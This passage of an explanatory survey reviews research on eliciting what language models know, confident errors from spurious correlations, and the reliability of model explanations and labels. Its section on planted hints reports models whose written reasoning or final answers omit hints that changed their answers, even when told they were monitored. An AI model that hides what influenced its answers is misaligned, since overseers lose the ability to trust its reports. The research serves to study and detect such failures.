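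Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, which suggests that the activations still contained the right answer and that the unsupervised methods had found something else. But Farquhar and colleagues measured these probes' accuracy on their training data, where a probe with thousands of weights can do well partly by memorising. Their plots are independent evidence that the activations contained the answer. In the second experiment, Chinchilla's activations formed two large groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group contained smaller ones according to the review.

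### Why the loss favours prominent features

CCS is named for its consistency term, but its accuracy seems to come mostly from its confidence term. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term in turn on five datasets where CCS worked well for Llama 2 7B. Average accuracies were 87% to 100% with both terms, 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, and 60% to 70% with only the consistency term.

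A small calculation shows how the confidence term favours prominent features. In a hypothetical model, after normalisation, one direction in the activations has the value +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Another has the value +3 for texts whose label agrees with Alice and −3 for texts whose label does not. One probe gives the first direction a weight of 1 and ignores the second, and another probe does the opposite.

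| Feature | Values of p for a pair | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0 | 0.072 |
| Agreement with Alice | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0 | 0.002 |

Both probes are perfectly consistent, but the one that follows Alice has about one-thirtieth of the loss. Larger weights would bring either loss close to zero, so the truth probe remains a possible solution. But training starts from small weights, where the larger feature gives the Alice probe a head start, as in the earlier example with two features.

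Schouten and Bloem found the same tendency in real activations. Probes trained with only the confidence term pointed largely in the direction along which the activations varied most. This often helps, because the two halves of a well-constructed pair differ mainly in truth, which makes truth one of the largest sources of variation. But when they also differ in something more prominent, the probes detect that feature instead of truth.

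They therefore propose a criterion that compares how well the two halves of a pair cancel out along a direction with how much the activations vary along it. One can calculate the best direction exactly, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights. Accuracy was similar to that of CCS. The calculation can also show that the pairs differ in several features, as they did in datasets where CCS was unreliable. A researcher could use this as a warning even without labels, but it would not show which feature was truth.

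Another proposal, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), is to sort the pairs into clusters and normalise each cluster separately. The paper notes that ordinary normalisation removes the most salient difference between the texts, the answer word, but that the next most salient difference may not be truth. When Canavan and colleagues tried the method on arithmetic problems with a planted opinion, it did not appreciably improve the accuracy of CCS or PCA.

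### Tests with more natural features

Real film reviews are unlikely to end with "Banana" or "Shed". In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested more natural features and a wider range of methods. Some methods used probes, and others prompted the model and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. They also tested *easy-to-hard generalisation*, which trains a probe on labelled easy statements, such as "larger than" comparisons of numbers, and applies it to harder ones.

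The first test ran Llama 3.1 8B on school arithmetic problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the researchers added an answer attributed to a professor to the prompt, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In two others, they changed the punctuation or grammatical tense of a randomly chosen solution.

| Added feature | Usual change in accuracy |
|---|---|
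| Agreement with a professor | Fall of more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement did the most harm because it was the most salient feature. This is plausible, but they inferred salience from the harm, so the explanation needs an independent measure of salience, such as how much each feature varies in the activations. A professor's opinion is also usually some evidence about an answer, unlike an exclamation mark, so a model that could not solve a problem might reasonably give the opinion some weight, even though here it was random.

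The second test used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two labels. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers agreed more with political leaning than with accuracy, as intended. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still agreed more with political leaning, except for some methods that combined many probes.

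A small model may lack the knowledge to judge whether a politician's claim is accurate, which could explain part of this result. Missing knowledge is a less likely explanation in a similar test, where the task was to identify sexually explicit comments from news sites, because the comments themselves contained the information needed. In that test, all but one of the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

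The third test mixed arithmetic solutions with political value claims, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and used Llama 3.1 70B. A good method should give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and value claims scores in between. The researchers measured

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G is the set of scores for arithmetic, P is the set for value claims, Var is the variance (a measure of how spread out the scores are), and μ is the average. The result is 1 if every value claim gets the same score and this equals the average arithmetic score. If both kinds of question have identical distributions of scores, it is 0.5. It can also fall well below that if a method merely separates arithmetic from politics. For example, it is 0.1 if both variances are 1 and the averages are 4 apart.

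No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, although some ranked the arithmetic solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. Their confidence was therefore about as high on value questions as on arithmetic, but for different reasons. CCS mainly separated the arithmetic from the politics, while a method that repeatedly reused the model's own answers as examples ended up marking all the politically liberal claims as correct (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026). The mixture is artificial, as the paper acknowledges, and probably made the two sources unusually easy to separate.

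Unbalanced training data can cause a different problem. If every solution in the training set is correct, the "True" and "False" labels always match the truth, so normalisation should remove truth together with the label. CCS and PCA performed significantly worse on such data. When every solution was incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with balanced data. This surprised the researchers, because normalisation should remove truth in that case too.

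### Combining many probes

If truth is not the most prominent feature, it might be one of the next most prominent. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, made from either random directions or the main PCA directions. One version weighted the probes by consensus, adding them one at a time and reversing any that disagreed with the existing group on more than half of the examples. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on easy statements with known answers.

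Only the combinations of PCA probes avoided following political leaning on the PolitiFact statements. They did not solve the problem with toxic comments, and no combination worked reliably on all the tests. Consensus can mislead because if most of the probes respond partly to the same distracting feature, they will agree for the wrong reason. Easy statements with known answers give better guidance, but a probe that correctly classifies "seven is larger than five" may still misclassify a political claim.

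### When the intended concept is salient

Unsupervised methods can work very well when the model already has a prominent representation of the concept that the researchers want. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let a model label a dataset for itself and then fine-tuned it on those labels. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

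α × P − I

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. If all the labels reflect one concept that the model understands, each should be easy to predict from the rest. The contradictions are simple ones, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct.

The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises labels one at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it can recover from early mistakes.

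| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging arithmetic solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

For the last task, the known labels were single human judgements, which were often unreliable. ICM also reached about 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, the same accuracy as training on the correct answers, while human annotators reached 60%. In a larger experiment, Wen and colleagues used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did about as well as an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

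The researchers then designed a task on which the method should fail. They imagined someone who liked only poems about the sun and asked Llama 70B to learn which of two poems was "better" by that standard. Exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, but the researchers didn't tell the model that this mattered. ICM did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that their method can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model.

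The poems show that the method cannot recover a private preference from unlabelled examples, but no method could with the same information. Canavan and colleagues' tests are more worrying because the prompt named the intended concept and most methods still followed a different one.

Wen and colleagues say that requiring labels to predict one another addresses Farquhar and colleagues' objection to methods that rely on logical consistency. This requirement excludes arbitrary patterns that the model could not predict. But labels that follow Alice's opinion are also easy to predict from one another and need not contain contradictions. The requirement therefore favours coherent concepts, of which truth is only one.

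ICM's own contribution is also in doubt. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) used much simpler methods, such as including the model's own answers as examples in the next prompt, and got close to the results of training on correct labels. When they ran the published ICM code on the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They could not fairly stop at the peak, because someone without correct labels would not know where it was.

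They also found a problem with the test on common misconceptions. Its consistency rule used information about which answers shared the same correct label. For instance, if several incompatible answers were all false, the rule required them to have the same label. If the model recognised one as false, it could label the others without knowing anything about them. This may have inflated ICM's 90.9% result.

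Shrivastava and colleagues emphasise that even their good results came under favourable conditions, with balanced data, questions that had definite answers, and no common feature more prominent than the truth. The successes and failures of unsupervised elicitation are therefore consistent with each other. It remains unclear how often those conditions hold for questions that people can't answer, which are the questions the methods are meant for.

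### Failures that stay silent

A researcher with labels can see that a probe follows Alice or political leaning, because its accuracy falls. Without labels, the researcher can't calculate accuracy, and can't detect the problem from the loss either. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, a probe that followed official wording could be as confident and consistent as one that followed truth. It could even have a lower loss if wording was more prominent in the activations.

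Most experiments also use labels in less obvious ways. Burns and colleagues used them to decide which end of the scale meant "true". Canavan and colleagues did the same, and also used them to choose the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified arithmetic problems. These choices are reasonable in a study, but they can make a method look more dependable than it would be for someone who had to choose a prompt, a layer and a direction without labels.

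Testing a method first on questions with known answers only partly solves the problem, because such datasets tend to be balanced and clean, and truth may be unusually prominent in them. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using an unsupervised method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. The method's users might not learn that it had followed the wrong feature until after a catastrophe.

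Researchers can plant a feature such as Alice's opinion and check whether the method follows it. A method that follows it is clearly unreliable, but one that passes may still follow a feature nobody thought to plant. Farquhar and colleagues warn that real data may contain patterns nobody has noticed, such as questions that all begin with "What" or "Why". They say they would be more optimistic if someone showed that models encode their own knowledge differently from the beliefs of people they simulate, or found an objective way to recognise that knowledge among the candidate features.

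Human labels remove much of the ambiguity when people know the right answers. But a probe trained on them could learn to predict what people believe, and wherever people are right, it would be as accurate as a probe that predicts what is true. The two probes would give different answers on questions that people get wrong, and training on the labels for those questions would favor the probe that repeats the error.

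### From activations to chatbot answers

These results do not transfer directly to chatbot answers, because the probes read a model's activations and don't produce the text that a user sees. If a probe tracks Alice's opinion, the model may still classify the review correctly when someone asks, because its output can depend on different features from the ones the probe found. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model's answers are true, since CCS was meant for cases where a model represents the truth but outputs something false.

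Canavan and colleagues also tested methods that used the model's own answers. On the PolitiFact statements, these methods too agreed more with political leaning than with accuracy, so the problem is not limited to probes. But the model was small, had not yet been trained as an assistant, and had to choose between "True" and "False" without reasoning first. Developers train chatbots further, partly to reduce political bias and unwarranted agreement, and many chatbots can also reason at length or look up a claim.

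A model without that further training may also have no view of its own to find. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post argued that a model trained only to continue human text contains nothing but simulations of people, and that a more settled view could arise only when developers train it to act as a particular kind of assistant. The instruction-tuned T5 was harder to distract, which fits this idea, but one older model is little evidence about current chatbots. To find out how readily a chatbot adopts a user's opinion, researchers need to test its answers.

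## Why confidence, repetition and explanations can fail to reveal an error

Most chatbot users can't examine the model's activations, but they can repeat a question, ask how sure the model is, or ask for its reasons. These checks catch some errors, but they work poorly when the error comes from a learned correlation, because the same correlation can affect every repeated answer, the stated confidence and the reasons.

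Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 20% of the time. If its errors are independent, so that an error in one run doesn't make an error in the next more likely, three runs are all wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If one learned correlation causes all the errors, the model may get the same questions wrong every time, and all three runs can be wrong in up to 20% of cases. The middle column of the table assumes that the correlation always produces the wrong answer on 10% of the questions and that errors on the rest are independent.

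| | Independent errors | Half the errors from a correlation | All errors from a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three runs are wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| The majority is wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% | 20% |

In the last column, three matching answers are no better evidence than one. In the middle column, taking the majority answer from many more runs would reduce the error rate to about 10%, but no further. In practice, errors are unlikely to be fully independent, if only because some questions are harder than others.

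### An experiment with invented people

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied such errors by building a correlation into training data that contained no false statements. They generated 20,000 fictional people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a field of study, an employer and the employer's city. They trained small language models on 50 differently worded descriptions of each of the first 10,000 people, then on questions and answers about 5,000 of those people.

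The researchers used a number ρ (rho) between 0 and 1 to set how strongly surnames predicted the other details. With probability ρ, a person had the value assigned to their surname, and otherwise the researchers drew the value at random. If the surname Howell was assigned the city of Camden and ρ was 0.9, about nine in ten Howells would come from Camden.

To test error detection, the researchers took 2,000 people from the training data and created new people who differed from them only in their middle names. They then asked the models where each person was born. The new people weren't in the data, so any city a model named for them was invented. The researchers tested five methods for telling the real answers from the invented ones. Three used the probabilities that the model assigned to words, one used its attention patterns, and one was a probe.

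Some of the methods worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most of them were unreliable. The same happened when the researchers gave SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, further training on the invented people.

When birthplaces are random, a model can only answer by recalling the individual, so an unfamiliar name should leave its probability spread across many cities. But if surnames are informative, "Howell" is enough to make Camden likely, and the model answers with similar confidence whether the person was in its training data or doesn't exist. As ρ rose, the invented answers matched the values assigned to the surnames more often.

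This confidence has a statistical basis, because if another Howell joined the same population, Camden would be the right answer about 90% of the time. But the confidence doesn't show whether the model recalled a fact about the person or guessed from the surname. The guess is wrong for most of the Howells whose birthplace the researchers drew at random.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

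Wang and colleagues also tried *refusal fine-tuning*, which adds training examples where the correct response to a question about an unfamiliar person is "I don't know". They measured how accurately the models answered questions about 5,000 known people and how often the models declined to answer questions about 5,000 unknown people. The unknown people's names followed the same distribution as the known people's, so the models could not simply learn to refuse unusual surnames.

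Both measures fell as ρ rose, in models with about a billion parameters as well as those with 100 million. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

Almost all of the accuracy that a mid-sized model lost on questions about known people came from refusals, and it hardly ever gave a wrong answer by following the surname. It said "I don't know" about people in its training data while answering questions about people who weren't. Wang and colleagues describe this as suppressed knowledge. It also looks like the model had trouble telling people it had seen in training from people it hadn't, because a name that follows the surname pattern gives less evidence either way.

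The wording of a question can have the same effect as a surname. In another experiment, the researchers varied how strongly questions about one attribute, such as profession, were linked to a fixed template. Without the link, a detector based on perplexity separated real from invented answers almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed as the link grew stronger.

### Confidence in larger models

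Nobody can set ρ for a model trained on the internet, so Wang and colleagues needed a substitute for it. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and four models: GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They then measured how often the names and terms in the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the answer:

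overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

If 100 articles mention one name, 50 mention another and 30 mention both, the overlap is 30/120 = 0.25.

When asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" had a higher overlap with the wrong answer (0.0785) than with the right one (0.0099), while Adve's own name had almost no overlap with either.

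Wang and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by overlap. In the groups with more overlap, the models rated their confidence higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and more of the ten answers agreed. They report that both patterns held even when the answers were wrong. They could run the other detection methods only on the two smaller open models, where every method did worse as overlap increased. In the group with the most overlap, most methods were barely better than guessing.

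Overlap is only a proxy for spurious correlation. Paris and France appear together in many articles because Paris is in France, and a model should be confident about that. Questions with high overlap may also differ in other ways, such as how well known their subjects are. The test with invented people is therefore better evidence that a correlation can cause undetected errors, while the Wikipedia test suggests that something similar happens in much larger models.

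*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that they also often stated high confidence in wrong answers. Their stated confidence was usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but it did not reliably distinguish between them.

### Why generalising makes guesses hard to detect

Wang and colleagues also proved a result about *kernel regression*, a method that predicts a new case from the training cases, giving more weight to those that resemble it. In their setup, each case is a point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1. In one region 99% of the labels are +1, and in another 99% are −1. Elsewhere the labels are random, so a model can only memorise them. The model's confidence is the size of its prediction, ignoring the sign, and the detector flags any prediction whose confidence is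 below a fixed threshold.

The average label in the first region is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The theorem covers models that fit every training case exactly and still predict new cases well. With enough data, such a model's confidence for new cases in either patterned region approaches 0.98. A detector with a threshold below that will therefore accept these guesses, including the 1% that are wrong. In the random region, confidence for new cases falls close to zero, so the detector catches the guesses there.

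A kernel model can avoid the problem if it treats every training case as unrelated to all others. It then predicts zero for anything new, which makes guesses trivial to detect. But such a model has only memorised its training data. It could give the birthplace of each Howell it had seen, but not of any other. A model is useful because it can apply patterns to new cases, but this ability also makes it confident about exceptions to those patterns.

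The theorem also holds for extremely wide neural networks under idealised training, because these behave like kernel models. Applying it to chatbots is an analogy. The theorem covers only detectors that apply a threshold to the model's own output, so it does not apply to checking an answer against an outside source.

### What repetition can detect

Repetition works well for errors that vary from run to run. The best-known method is *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented in the journal *Nature*. It samples several answers to the same question, usually ten, and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In its simplest version, the entropy is

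H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. One of their questions asks for the target of the drug sotorasib. The right answer is a protein variant called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D instead. If six of ten answers were G12C and four were G12D, the entropy would be 0.67, a warning that the model was unsure. If all ten were G12C, it would be zero. It would also be zero if all ten were G12D.

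Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, averaged 0.691. Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence that arbitrary errors were a major part of the mistakes models made at the time. They also state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. The method can also raise false alarms. When one model gave a launch date sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method counted these as different answers.

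Measures of uncertainty may therefore track an answer's stability more closely than its correctness. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested four such measures on 16 older open models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, no measure differed significantly between right and wrong answers, but all four differed between answers that stayed the same when the researchers varied the prompt and answers that changed. The pattern was less clear on the other two sets they examined most closely, where several measures distinguished right from wrong answers.

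A model's accuracy can also stay the same while its answers change. On a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% whatever the order of the options, yet reordering them changed its answers to about 60% of the questions. Repeating those questions in varied forms would expose many errors, but on TruthfulQA, most of the errors persisted.

Persistent errors may have become more common as developers trained models to act as assistants. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on about 22,000 factual questions before and after this training. They counted the wrong answers to which a model assigned an average probability of at least 0.95 per token. Each model gave 38 to 104 such answers before the training and 560 to 2,061 after it.

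Part of this increase reflects a general rise in confidence, since the number of confident right answers also grew. But the share of confident answers that were wrong rose too, from 3–4% to 11–26%. The difference shrank but remained when both versions received the same plain prompt, so the chat format does not fully explain the increase.

Huang and colleagues then sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error. In 68.4% of cases, the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the original models but only 0.51, about the same as guessing, on the assistants. Farquhar and colleagues had obtained 0.79 with assistant models, so this can't be a general effect of assistant training. The two studies shared some questions but used mostly different models. A model may also repeat an error because it has learned a false statement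 rather than a spurious correlation.

Letting a model express doubt seems to help with many persistent errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two small models each question in several wordings and with different settings. Of the questions that a model first got wrong, 36% never produced a right answer or an expression of doubt when the instructions asked only for an answer. When the researchers added a version of the instructions that invited the model to say "I don't know", this fell to 4%, and another 32% produced at least one expression of doubt.

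One such expression among all the attempts was enough to count, however, so a person who asked once could still get a confident wrong answer. The remaining 4% were hard to detect. Seven methods based on uncertainty missed 50.4% of them on average, although the methods varied widely. (Kim and colleagues call persistent errors "confabulations", the word that Farquhar and colleagues use for errors that vary.)

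### Planting a hint and reading the explanation

A model's explanation might reveal a shortcut that repetition cannot. Researchers test this by asking the same question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B with the hint, the hint presumably influenced it. The researchers then check whether its written reasoning mentions this influence.

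According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that suggested answers could sway models whose explanations never mentioned the suggestions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often two reasoning models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases that another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, had little to do with model size, and also depended on the kind of hint.

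| Hint | Reasoning that acknowledged its influence |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The results depend heavily on how researchers define acknowledgement. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, the acknowledgement rate for the professor's opinion was 53.9%. A second method, which also counted any matching phrase, such as a statement that the professor believes something, gave a rate of 97.3%. This suggests that the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not present the opinion as a reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 74.8%, compared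 with 39% in the earlier study, perhaps because Young used more explicit hints.

Many people read only the final answer, which is much less informative than the reasoning. A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing the acknowledgement, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

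### Asking about the hint directly

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), 11 models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered questions that contained misleading hints. Only 20.7% of the responses mentioned the hint. This figure is not comparable with Young's because it includes cases where the model ignored the hint and so had less reason to mention it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate only to 21.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

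When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them, but the question was leading, and models often agree with what a question suggests. In another of Mehta's experiments, models told to look for hints and report them did so every time there was a hint, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials where there were none. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models more likely to follow the hints.

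A person who asks a chatbot whether something influenced its answer may get a yes whether or not it did. Explanations can also cite clues that had little effect on the answer, as some did with the arrows and circles on medical images in the MedQA-MM audit.

### Incomplete or misleading explanations

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments confuse explanations that misrepresent how the model reached its answer with explanations that are accurate but incomplete. Any short description of a large network's computation has to leave out a great deal.

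They took explanations from small models that had failed to mention a hint and replaced each whole explanation with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of their tests, and up to 60% in one, so the written reasoning did contribute to the answer in those cases. When the hint was a professor's opinion, sampling more explanations made it more likely that one would mention the hint. With 16 explanations, the chance of at least one mention was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the two others. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was a tag in the question's data or a black square beside an option.

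The objection is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning altogether. Zaman and Srivastava say only that an omission does not prove an explanation unfaithful. But an explanation that leaves out a shortcut does not help someone find out whether the model used it, even if the explanation is merely incomplete rather than misleading.

A learned correlation is probably harder to find in an explanation than a planted hint. The hint is a sentence or mark in the prompt that the model can quote, while a link between a surname and a city comes from thousands of training examples. Shortcuts also usually lead to the right answer, unlike most planted hints. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with helpful and harmful hints. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

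## Failures in analysis work: labelling, judging and fact-checking

People also use AI models in bulk, for example to label thousands of posts, grade other models' answers or check claims. They work with the totals and may never read most of the individual outputs. Errors that follow a surface feature don't cancel out in those totals, and can make two groups look different when they are the same.

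### A false difference at 94% accuracy

Suppose a researcher wants to compare how common abuse is in two online communities, A and B, and collects 500 posts from each. Each sample contains 100 abusive posts, and the model detects all of them. But it also flags 60 harmless posts from community A because they contain dialect words it has learned to associate with abuse.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
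| Abusive posts, all flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless posts flagged by mistake | 60 | 0 |
| Harmless posts not flagged | 340 | 400 |
| Measured rate of abuse | 32% | 20% |
| True rate of abuse | 20% | 20% |

The model labels 940 of the 1,000 posts correctly, an accuracy of 94%, yet the 12-percentage-point difference the researcher finds between the groups exists only in the model's labels. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.000015, which means that chance alone would almost never produce such a large gap in the labels. Collecting more posts of the same kind would lower the p-value further but would not remove the 12-point difference.

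If each group had 30 of the 60 mistakes, accuracy would still be 94%. Both measured rates would be 26%, which is too high, but the comparison between them would be right. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether a comparison between groups is reliable.

Random labelling errors usually hide real differences between groups. Suppose 90 of 300 posts in one group and 60 of 300 in another are abusive, and the model mislabels a random 20% of all posts. The model would label about 114 and 96 posts as abusive, so the difference would shrink from 10 percentage points to 6. The p-value would rise from about 0.005 to 0.12, and the researcher would probably report no significant difference.

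Dialect is a realistic source of labelling errors. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested whether models link dialect speakers with traits such as unfriendliness. It also compared dialect with merely noisy text, which helps separate a reaction to dialect from a reaction to odd spelling. But it did not test whether models label abuse correctly, so the figure of 60 mistakes above is still invented.

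### Names and gender words

An experimenter can trace an error to a surface feature by changing only that feature. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) had models label the attitude that a sentence expresses towards a politician, and changed only the politician's name. Models gave more positive labels to left-leaning politicians and more negative ones to far-right politicians. Larger models showed a stronger bias. Anyone who used such labels to compare how newspapers write about politicians could mistake the model's bias for bias in the newspapers.

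In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) studied a similar problem in medicine and tried to fix it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had a particular disease. They asked each question twice, changing only the word for the patient's gender. Across 16 diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant to the diagnosis, the answer changed in 25.1% of cases, from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension.

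The evidence of disease was the same both times, so whenever the two answers differed, at least one must have been wrong. But the summary also stayed the same, and if it still called the patient "she" when the question said "male", the contradiction may have caused some of the changes. In an earlier study that Sakib and colleagues cite, Zack and colleagues (2024) found that a larger model, GPT-4, was also affected. Changing only a patient's gender or race affected its ability to rank the correct diagnosis first in 37% of cases.

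The repair does not require anyone to know which feature is misleading the model. It uses the *logit lens*, a technique that converts the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words. At each layer, the researchers calculate

margin = score for "Yes" − score for "No"

They then compare the margin at an early layer, where the model's answer first seems to settle, with the margin at the final layer.

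| Early and final layers | Correction |
|---|---|
| Same answer, and the margin grows | Push towards that answer |
| Both "Yes", but the margin hardly grows | Push towards "No" |
| Both "No", but the margin hardly grows | None |
| Different answers | None |

In the main experiment, the push was as large as the early margin. Pushing the model towards an answer it already favours can still change the result, because the model sometimes writes a different answer from the one its activations favoured just before it began to write.

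The method corrected 17.7% of the model's wrong answers and spoiled 1.3% of its right ones. Because right answers were far more common, it spoiled roughly one answer for every two it corrected. The net gain was 201 right answers out of about 17,000, or just over one percentage point.

After the repair, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. It fell most for hypertension (from 53.5% to 38.0%) and diabetes (from 35.1% to 21.5%), but rose by about three and a half points for two other diseases. Consistency alone is not enough to show that the repair works, because a model that answered "Yes" for every patient would be perfectly consistent. The repair also corrected 19.8% of the errors that depended on gender and only 4.9% of the others, which is better evidence that it acts on the gender effect specifically. The gender-dependent errors were not simply easier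 to correct, since pushing every wrong answer equally hard towards the right one corrected 13.7% of them and 14.8% of the others.

Instructions did worse. Asking the model for an objective, neutral evaluation corrected 20.5% of its errors but made 3.6% of its correct answers wrong, a net loss of 83 correct answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 35.7% of errors and made 47.5% of correct answers wrong, although the second figure includes responses without a usable answer. All the models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

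### Research conclusions that depend on the model

Usually nobody knows why a model mislabelled a text. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to a wrong research conclusion, without tracing them to a cause. ("Hacking" here means getting a wrong result through the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose.)

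They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran the same regression with human labels and with the model's labels, and checked whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant. The model's labels could produce a false positive, miss a real difference or reverse its direction. The researchers combined these errors as

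risk = ½ × (false positives + misses + reversals)

where false positives are a share of the hypotheses without a real difference, and misses and reversals are shares of those with one.

The risk was 31% for the strongest models and 50% for the smallest. Someone who reported "no difference" every time would also have a 50% risk, because they would miss every real difference but never raise a false alarm. Models missed 31% to 59% of the real differences, depending on model size. When they found one in the right direction, their estimate of its size was off by 41% to 77% on average. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for classifying ideology or the framing of an issue with some models and prompts.

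Part of this risk comes from treating 0.05 as a sharp boundary. If slightly different labels move a p-value from 0.04 to 0.06, that counts as a wrong conclusion, even though the estimated difference may hardly have changed. Error rates were close to 70% for p-values near the boundary. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so real material may be harder to label. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3. More accurate models had a lower risk, so current ones would probably do better, but high accuracy did not remove the risk in this study.

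A dishonest researcher could usually get the result they wanted by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%.

These figures are compatible with another finding, that the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk (the task explained 21% and the model's performance 8%). Even if no prompt is worse than the others on average, one of them can still give the desired result on a particular hypothesis. If each of the 90 combinations of 18 models and five prompts had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 99%. Real combinations share many errors, but they also produce false positives more than 5% of the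 time.

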